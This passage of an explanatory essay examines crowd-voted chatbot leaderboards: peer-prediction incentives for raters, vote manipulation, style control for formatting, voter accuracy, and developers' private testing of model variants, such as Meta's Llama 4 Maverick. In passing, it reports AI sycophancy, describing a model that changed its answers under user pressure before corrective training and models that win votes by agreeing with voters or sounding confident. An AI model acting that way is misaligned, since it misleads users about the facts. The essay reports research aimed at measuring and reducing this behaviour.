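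| Report | Pay if the other rater picks A | Pay if the other rater picks B | Expected pay for a rater who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.95 | $1.57 | $1.35 |
| B | $0.39 | $1.78 | $1.29 |

The rater still thinks B will probably win but no longer gains by reporting B, because that report amounts to an 80% forecast for B and the rater believes the chance is 65%. A rater who prefers B also does better by being honest, expecting $1.50 compared with $1.45 for reporting A, so honesty is an equilibrium.

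Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If all the raters report B whatever they think, each earns $1.78 every time, more than honest raters of either kind can expect. A rater who switched to A would earn only $1.57, so nobody gains by switching. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports no longer depend on what anyone prefers. The scheme makes the beauty contest harmless only while raters don't notice that they could all earn more by always reporting B.

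The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers repeatedly play a simple peer prediction game, with the possible earnings on display. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better. People who had no financial reason to be truthful reported more honestly than those playing the game. This supports treating unpaid arena votes as sincere, although the workers' task was much simpler than comparing two chatbots.

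*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the original scheme also requires the organizer to know the forecasts beforehand. A company that already knew what each kind of rater expected the others to say would have less need to ask the raters.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec found a way to do without that knowledge, which was to ask the raters for it. Under the scheme, which Prelec named the Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

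information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The score is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A second score rewards raters for making accurate predictions.

Suppose that 30 of 100 raters choose A and predict that 35% will choose it, while the other 70 choose B and predict 20% for A. The geometric mean of the predictions for A is 23.7%, so each rater who chose A scores ln(0.30/0.237), or about +0.24. The geometric mean for B is 75.2%, but only 70% chose it, so each of those raters scores about −0.07. Adding the score for prediction accuracy changes these scores only slightly, to +0.23 for those who chose A and −0.10 for those who chose B. The minority scores higher, whereas paying raters for matching each other would have put it at a disadvantage.

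Raters can't know in advance which answer will be more common than predicted. But people who prefer A expect it to be more common than other raters do, and the same is true of people who prefer B, so both groups expect their honest answer to be the better choice. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, summarize the formal result that in a very large group, honesty is an equilibrium and the organizer never needs to know the right answer.

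These schemes depend on a rater's own taste changing what the rater expects of others. Suppose a rater likes terse answers but knows from long experience that other people like cheerful, padded ones. Preferring a terse answer gives this rater no new information about what others like. A rater with the opposite taste and the same experience would make the same forecast, so the schemes could not distinguish between the two raters.

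### The surprisingly popular answer

The same comparison between votes and predictions can help pick an answer as well as decide what to pay for one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

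Suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it were not. People who are unsure which is true will predict a figure between the two. If the actual figure is 60%, "no" is more popular than people predicted. The rule is to choose the answer that beats its predicted share, so it chooses "no" even though most people voted "yes".

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions. Most predictions for the general-knowledge questions lay between 40% and 60%, so the rule was unlikely to overturn a majority.

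One test used the market prices of artworks. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only about 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person. Shared knowledge also gets too much weight in Morris and Shin's model, but there the players are trying to match one another, which the professionals were not. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

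Some judgments of AI answers are like the Philadelphia question. If one of two AI-written letters to a landlord cites an invented law, most readers may prefer that letter and expect others to prefer it too. The few who know housing law will choose the other letter and expect to be outvoted. Asking people to predict how others will vote, as well as to vote themselves, could help identify what those few know.

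The rule makes less sense when the question is one of taste. In the example with 100 raters, A is surprisingly popular, but 70 of them like B better. If the question was which letter they would rather send, there is no hidden fact for A's surprising popularity to reveal. An arena that applied the rule to every battle would sometimes overrule sincere majorities for no good reason.

### Attempts to use these schemes for preference data

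*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment scheme designed for comparisons that needs neither predictions nor known forecasts. It uses a third answer, C. If a rater says A is better than B, the company looks at one colleague who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. The rater earns a bonus if the first colleague preferred C and pays a penalty if the second did. The reasoning is that someone who finds A better than B should expect C to do better against B than against A.

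Under this scheme, uninformative equilibria still exist but no longer pay. If all raters click at random, or always choose the answer on the left, the bonus and the penalty cancel out on average and everyone earns zero. Honest raters earn a positive amount. Raters would earn just as much in an equilibrium where everyone reports the opposite of what they think, but a group of strangers seems unlikely to settle on it.

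Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of these people would have earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone's answers had been random. But the researchers had chosen a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 from similar parts of Japan, to suit the assumptions of their model. And since nobody ranked the sushi to earn these payments, the test can't show whether real raters would respond to them.

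The scheme assumes that raters have broadly similar tastes, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable for the quality of AI answers but not for politics. The scheme fails for a rater who knows that the others disagree. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, but expects others to choose C over B 40% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. If each bonus or penalty is $2, the rater loses 30 cents on average by reporting honestly and gains 30 cents by reporting the opposite. The rater who prefers A and expects 65% of the others to pick B is in much the same position.

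The way companies turn scores into money can also weaken the incentive to be honest. These schemes make honesty the best way to earn a high average score. But if only raters above some threshold get a bonus, raters care about their chance of clearing it, and a less honest strategy with more variable scores may improve that chance. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose one that does for judgments with two possible values, such as A or B.

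Mytsyk and colleagues recently applied the truth serum to a language model instead of people. They had the model produce several answers to the same true-or-false question while a user pressed for one side, and used the truth serum's scores as the reward in training. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of the three other peer-prediction rules they tried, the one that rewards rarer answers more also worked, while two versions of a rule without that extra reward did not. They conjecture that the extra reward explains the difference, though they tested only four rules on one dataset.

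*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluation. It scores a model's answer by how much the answer helps a second model predict what a third will say. These studies show that the schemes can work without a human answer key. They don't show whether a company could use them to pay thousands of raters, who can talk to each other online, and the results from online workers in the 2014 experiment give some reason to doubt it.

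### Votes cast to move a ranking

A rater who guesses what others will like wants to agree with the crowd, while an insincere voter wants to change the result. How easily the voter can do this depends partly on how the ranking combines votes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, a model's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other models. The proof assumes that every pair meets equally often, and Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the result may fail when pairings are uneven. Arena's pairings are uneven, but it weights votes to compensate, so the Borda count should still be a good guide to how its ranking behaves.

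Under a Borda count, the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose that models A and B split their battles evenly, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 62.5%, so B ranks higher. If voters then start choosing C over B more often, so that B wins only 65% of those battles, B's average falls to 57.5% and A moves ahead, even though no vote involving A has changed.

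The count also ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people who care about what a model learns may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, even without being paid.

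Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far manipulation could shift a ranking, using a public set of about 100,000 arena votes on 55 models. They considered insincere votes, sincere votes on a slanted selection of requests, and the entry of extra models, including copies that a developer submits. At most, a single strategy could lift a model 15 to 20 places, and a combination of two could lift one 45 places. With the most effective kind of insincere voting, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places with up to 10,000 votes, or about a tenth of the total. A rise of two or three places often required less than 2% of the total.

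They ran these tests on stored votes and did not try to influence a live ranking. Their main results for insincere voting also assume that the voter can tell which models wrote the answers, which is often possible but not always. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the board. Arena's text board has more than nine million votes, so a tenth would be over 900,000. Its smaller boards are closer in size to the dataset and presumably easier to move. Models were easiest to lift when several others scored just above them, as is true of many models near the top of the text board.

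Fleisig and colleagues suggest that sites guard against insincere votes by blocking bots, requiring verified accounts, stopping people from viewing many battles without voting, and looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. A sincere voter's choices should help some models and hurt others. They also suggest that sites counter slanted requests by sorting requests into groups, such as by language, and giving each group equal weight.

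Another option is to change how the site counts votes. Among Pacific island countries, Kiribati has used the standard Borda count in some elections, while Nauru uses a variant that gives one point to a voter's first choice, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third, and so on. Researchers have documented strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates in both countries, but these tactics seem much less effective in Nauru. When Fleisig and colleagues built a similar weighting into the Bradley-Terry fit, the largest rise that extra models could produce fell from 15 places to 8. The average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change prevents the most extreme jumps but not the small ones.

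## What wins votes: presentation and substance

Most arena votes are probably sincere, but a sincere vote can depend on how an answer looks as well as on what it contains. Suppose the tenant asks what to do about the broken boiler, and both models give the same correct advice. One writes a plain paragraph, while the other uses steps with headings and puts the deadline for a complaint in bold. The tenant may vote for the second answer because it looks more professional, or because the deadline was quicker to find. Anyone who reads the ranking as a measure of quality needs to know which reason it was, but a developer trying to guess average taste doesn't, as long as the formatting wins votes.

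### How style control works

Arena deals with presentation through style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in August 2024. They wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. Their method adds measures of each answer's appearance to the Bradley-Terry fit:

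log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, and a and b are the two models' scores. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the number of bold phrases, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across battles. Each w is a weight that the fitting program estimates from the votes along with the scores. Without the w and d terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

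If models A and B have equal scores and A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text than B's, a weight of 0.174 for bold gives A log-odds of 0.174, or odds of 1.19 to 1. A should therefore win about 54% of such battles.

The program can separate a model from its style because no model formats every answer the same way. If models tend to do better when they use more bold than their opponents, the program gives bold a positive weight. It then attributes part of the success of a model that uses a lot of bold to the formatting, which lowers the model's own score.

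The first version adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) double an answer of 20 tokens but hardly matter in an answer of 500. Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

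LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and to an answer's emotional tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

The text board appears to use the adjusted ranking by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched the search board's default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 because style seemed to work differently there. That switch would make little sense if the ordinary fit had already been the default. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the changelog has covered every change of method since July 2025, and up to late October 2026 the changelog listed no such switch for the text board. So the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November is probably what remains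 after adjusting for length and formatting.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for influences unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Votes in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the fit. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. It is less clear whether an arena should also remove the advantage of a clear layout.

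### What French voters preferred

The most detailed public analysis comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for the site. The main analysis covers 116 models, each with at least 100 battles.

They reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted, because in 11% of battles the user kept chatting afterward, and that later text could not have influenced the vote.

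The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. All estimates control for which model wrote each answer. The last column converts the full-model estimates into rating points.

| Feature | Feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well | Full model, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
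| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 18 |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 11 |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 3 |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 4 |
| Length | | | +8.3% | 14 |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% | 27 |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with a lot of bold usually has headers and lists too, and is longer. When the fit includes only bold, the estimate for bold also includes effects of the other features. Even the full model can't separate the effects cleanly, so its figure for lists, for example, doesn't show that voters are indifferent to lists.

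A 19% increase in the odds equals 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 rating points. That is twice the 15-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board in September 2026, and slightly more than the gap in November. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since the two sites have different voters and Arena's default ranking probably already adjusts for bold text.

The 30-point figure applies to a difference in how much bold two answers use in one battle. If both use the same amount, neither gains, and a model that usually formats heavily will lose the advantage against an opponent that formats even more.

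Vocabulary variety is measured as the share of distinct words in a 50-word window that slides along the answer, so a window with 40 distinct words scores 0.8. Dividing the number of distinct words by the total is simpler, but it penalizes long answers because common words recur. The windowed measure was almost unrelated to length in these data, and the result held when the researchers removed grammatical words, left out capitalized words as a rough way to exclude names, or used a different measure of variety.

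It isn't clear why voters favor variety. They may partly be reacting against padding, since repetition lowers the variety score. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a varied vocabulary may also reflect specific terms that suit the topic. The association with variety was stronger for long answers (+16.5%) than for short ones (+4.5%). Length showed the opposite pattern, with 44.6% higher odds per standard deviation among short answers but only 6.3% among long ones. Voters apparently want an answer to be long enough, and beyond that point they care more about its content than about extra length.

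These factors explain only part of how people vote. The fit classified 63.5% of the votes correctly from formatting and the models' identities, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2%.

### Longer conversations

Bold text mattered much less when people chatted for more than one turn before voting. In the formatting model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-turn battles (46 rating points) and 7.4% higher odds in longer ones (12 points). In the full model, the increase in odds fell from 15.8% to 3.1% for bold text, but only from 16.2% to 13.7% for vocabulary variety.

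One possible explanation is that readers use layout as a first clue. After one answer from each model, they know little about the models, and headings and bold phrases suggest care. After several turns they have also seen whether each model follows instructions and accepts corrections, so they rely less on layout.

But the users decided whether to continue. Perhaps people go on chatting when the first two answers are close in quality, or when bold text is little help with their task. Allowing the effect of formatting to differ by subject left the gap between short and long conversations almost unchanged, which makes subject matter a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other differences between the people who stopped and those who went on. Whatever the reason, 89% of the battles ended after a single turn, so the ranking mostly reflects the kind of vote in which bold text counts most.

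### How far the ranking moves

Adjusting for formatting alone changed the Compar:IA ratings only slightly, with a correlation of 0.985 between the old and new ratings. But many models have similar ratings, so a small change can move a model many places. Mistral Large 2512 dropped from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that uses heavy formatting, dropped 48.

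The public Compar:IA leaderboard, which uses more recent votes and its own version of style control, also showed large changes in rank. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

Someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model may find the adjusted order more sensible, but that belief can't validate this evaluation because, as Zilinskas and colleagues note, it comes from other evaluations.

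### Bias or part of a good answer

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that have known answers, using between 10 and 38 models for each. Adjusting the ranking for formatting made it agree slightly less well with all seven. If formatting swayed voters without making answers better, the adjustment should have improved the agreement. The rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and from 0.753 to 0.741 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

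The adjusted ranking did worse than the unadjusted one on all seven benchmarks, but every confidence interval included zero, so the study doesn't show that the adjustment made the ranking worse. The benchmarks also share many of the same models, so they are not seven independent tests. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest on the live site, were missing from the comparison with the Epoch index. Still, the results count against the confident claim that style control turns a popularity ranking into a capability ranking. The fuller adjustment, which also removed the influence of length and language, did worse than the unadjusted ranking on six of the seven benchmarks.

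The benchmarks can't settle whether formatting is a bias, though. Suppose the best-funded developers train their models to be good at science and also to write tidy answers. Bold text would then correlate with scientific ability even if it didn't help readers, and removing its influence would lower the correlation with benchmark scores. Conversely, better layout can make an answer much more useful without showing any more knowledge of physics.

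Two other results fit the idea that voters like formatting where it is useful. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests by task and found that responses with more code blocks had 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6% lower odds on writing tasks. Responses with more bold text had higher odds in eight of the nine kinds of task, including 39% higher odds for advice, where a reader may want to find the main point quickly. The exception was translation, where bold has no obvious purpose, though that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These comparisons are exploratory because the researchers sorted the requests by keywords and have not validated the method.

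The statistical fit can't distinguish between these explanations, because answers with more bold also differed in other ways. An answer that makes several distinct points may use more bold, and the voter may be responding to the points. Li and colleagues gave a similar example for length. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit the answer deserves.

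An arena could separate the effects of presentation and substance by showing half its voters an answer with bold text and the other half the same answer without it, against the same opponent. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would be due to the bold. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. They predict that adding or removing formatting would change more votes in single-turn battles than in longer conversations.

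Researchers have already done many experiments of this kind on teaching materials. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, headings, emphasis and other visual cues helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems, and reduced the mental effort they reported. So structure can make a text better for its reader even when it adds no information. These findings may not apply to votes between chatbots, however, because voters are choosing between answers rather than studying a lesson, and a chatbot's habitual heavy use of bold is different from a well-placed heading in a textbook.

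The arena experiment would show whether bold text wins votes, but not whether voters are right to like it. To find that out, researchers would also have to test the readers, for example by asking them afterwards what the deadline was and what they should do first.

### Whether voters notice mistakes

Votes on answers that contain false statements test how well votes track quality more clearly than votes on layout do, because layout can help a reader but a false statement rarely does. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers containing planted flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

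A reader can see at a glance that an answer is short or clumsy, but has to know or look up the facts to catch a false one. Some judges may also have reasonably preferred a full answer with a small error to one that left out most of what they needed. The result is still a problem for any ranking based on quick comparisons, because a developer can fix length and grammar far more easily than factual errors.

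In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues, who founded Arena, tested its voters using 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and used search engines to check the facts. They spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| Agreement between | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
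|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed disagreements among the experts mostly to requests with no single right answer. Voters agreed with experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

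These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Voters favored it 76 to 81% of the time and the experts 83 to 89%. Ignoring ties, a voter and an expert choosing independently at those rates would agree on 67 to 75% of battles by chance. The actual rates, 73 to 83%, are not far above that. The chance level would be lower if the judges declared many ties, but the test is still weak evidence that individual voters can recognize the better answer.

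It is somewhat better evidence about the ranking. Voters and experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest of the three models, and the experts put it further ahead. Random mistakes by voters would produce this pattern. If one vote in five went to the wrong answer at random, a model that should win 60% of its battles would win 56%. Its lead would shrink, but with enough votes it would still rank higher.

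Mistakes that all favor the same kind of answer are more harmful. If voters regularly mistake confidence for knowledge, a confident but less accurate model can overtake a better one, and collecting more votes will only make the wrong order look more certain. Style control can correct for this only if someone measures the feature that misleads voters, and false statements are harder to count across millions of answers than bold phrases. [Other ways to please a voter], such as agreeing with the voter's opinions, are also hard to measure.

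Surge AI, a critic of Arena, examined 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large. In another, an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene beat one that placed it correctly. Surge blames voters who skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold headings and emoji.

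The two examples are convincing, but the 52% figure is doubtful. Someone who tossed a coin for each battle would disagree with a careful judge about half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean that the votes contain no information about quality. If that were true of arena votes in general, the unadjusted Compar:IA ranking would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.75 with a test of graduate-level science. Compar:IA has different voters, but its ranking has a correlation of 0.79 with Arena's across 49 models.

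Both results could be right about the votes they cover. Chiang and colleagues chose battles between unequal models, where the better answer was often easy to spot. When two strong models compete, their answers may differ only in small errors that only an expert would catch, or in matters of taste on which Surge's judges and the voter disagreed. How often Surge disagreed also depends on which 500 votes it picked and how it treated close calls.

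Surge has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells AI developers judgments and training data from its own paid raters, so it stands to gain if developers lose confidence in unpaid volunteers. Scale AI, which also sells human judgments, runs a competing ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes its own style control. Arena's founders also had a stake in their result. Arena was still a university project when they tested its voters, but it now sells evaluations based on those voters' judgments.

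Replacing human voters with a language model would not clearly help. In the Berkeley test, GPT-4 agreed with the two experts on 76 to 81% of battles, about as often as the voters did. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

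## Choosing the model variant that voters like best

A developer that wants a high ranking can find out what voters like before it releases a model. Late in development, a company usually has several variants of a new model, trained on slightly different data or with different settings. It can enter them all in an arena under codenames, release the one that scores highest and drop the rest. Arena tells its users that companies do this, and that only the released model's score goes on the leaderboard. Some readers in the newspaper guessing contests similarly tried the game on friends before choosing a number.

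When a developer picks the variant with the highest score, part of the gain is luck, because every score contains some random error and the top variant has probably won more than its share of close votes. The rest of the gain comes from voters actually preferring that variant, and only this part lasts when new voters judge the model.

### How much of the gain is luck

The standard error of a rating is the typical size of its random error. When a model is matched against models of similar strength, the standard error is roughly 347/√n rating points, where n is the number of battles. About 1,200 battles give a standard error of 10 points. For Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes, the formula gives 5.3 points, about half of Arena's published margin of error.

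Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes the highest rating. The measured ratings differ only by chance. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the published score is likely to be about 15 points too high.

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess with about 1,200 votes each | Expected excess with about 4,800 votes each |
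|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

Votes cast after release dilute the error. If the final rating combines 1,200 votes from private testing with 3,600 new ones, a rating that was 15 points too high ends up about 4 points too high. If the arena counts only the new votes, the error disappears.

Real variants differ from each other, so selection also favors fit with voters' preferences. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best should be about 34 points above the average. This gain divides in proportion to the two variances, 400 and 100, so about 28 points are fit and 7 are luck. Luck matters less here than with identical variants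 because a variant with a real lead will often win despite the noise.

A 28-point gain in fit can come from usefulness, manner, or both. The final candidates have probably all passed the same internal tests, so they may differ less in usefulness than in manner. Suppose differences in usefulness alone would give the true ratings a standard deviation of 6 points, and unrelated differences in manner would give them one of 19, for a combined standard deviation of about 20. Then about 25 of the 28 points come from manner and fewer than 3 from usefulness. The test would mostly select for appealing manner, even if the developer wanted only the best model. If the candidates differed mainly in usefulness, the same procedure would mostly select for usefulness.

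### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick. It advertised Maverick with an arena score of 1,417. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers soon discovered the Maverick in the arena was not the one Meta had released. Meta said it had been experimenting.

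In a response quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy the way it expected developers to. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the version with the high score was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of that model's battles for people to inspect, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site and promised to change its rules. Meta's launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, did credit the score to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed this in a list of Maverick's strengths.

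The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The low rank doesn't prove that the released model was bad. The Decoder notes that many of the scores were close together, and that an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above two widely used Claude models. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a 30-place difference, and Arena said that Meta had tuned the higher-ranked version for voters.

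In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta after years as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He worked on long-term research and did not lead the Llama 4 team, so some of his account may be secondhand. If it is right, no single model produced all the scores that Meta advertised.

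Meta chose a variant of Maverick that voters liked but released a different one to the public. If it had released the experimental version, people who downloaded Maverick would at least have received the model that came second.

### An audit of private testing

Later in 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena so far. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. By their account, quoted by Willison, the study began when they noticed that a Cohere model was appearing in few battles. They wrote to Arena's organizers in November 2024 and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at a time. Cohere stood to gain from a change in the rules, but Singh and colleagues published the codenames behind their counts, which lets others check the counts.

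The researchers analyzed about 2 million battles and leaderboard records for 243 models. The public data leave out private tests, so between January and March 2025 they used a script to run 5,864 battles on the site and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena filters out such battles, so they did not affect the ranking. The researchers used the answers to attribute 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and 1 each to several smaller developers. They found another 16 Meta variants on the board for models that interpret images.

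The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer. Some of Arena's own test models answered that they were ChatGPT. The period also covered the weeks just before Llama 4 came out, when Meta had more to test than usual. But Arena did not deny the testing. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena said it had helped Meta before the Llama 4 release, as it had helped many other developers.

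Singh and colleagues accused Arena of offering private testing to a few favored companies without disclosing it. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, published a policy covering unreleased models. It added that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

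The reply only partly answers the charge of secrecy. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. LMArena later added the rule to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. Permission to test 27 variants is of little use to a small lab that doesn't know about it or can't afford to train that many.

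### Disagreement about the size of the gain

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests several variants and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but an appendix to their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The first result implies that the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second implies about 27. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, mentions neither gain.

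Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulated gain depends entirely on this spread, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It also objected that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between variants. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave open how large the real differences are.

The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck alone inflates the best variant's score. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate that the best score would be 17.7 points too high. Their formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N the number of variants, gives an upper limit, and the exact expected excess is about 14 points. Arena simulated the same situation using its own data and found an excess of about 11 points. It called the effect minimal and said that it vanishes as new votes arrive. But 11 points is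 more than the 7-point gap between first and second place on the text board in November 2026, so luck could determine which model ranks first in the days after a launch, when a model gets the most attention.

Singh and colleagues also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error, which were 27 points for the higher score and about 20 for the lower. The intervals overlap, so the gap is not evidence that one copy was better.

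With margins that wide, a 17-point gap between two copies of the same model is an ordinary result, as Arena said. But a developer that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from the noise. With two copies and these margins, the expected gain is about 7 points.

The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both had done well on Cohere's internal tests, though on somewhat different tasks. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. If the margins of error were similar to those for the smaller model, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. A company choosing between the two without the votes would have had an even chance of releasing the lower-scoring one.

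### Votes and requests as training data

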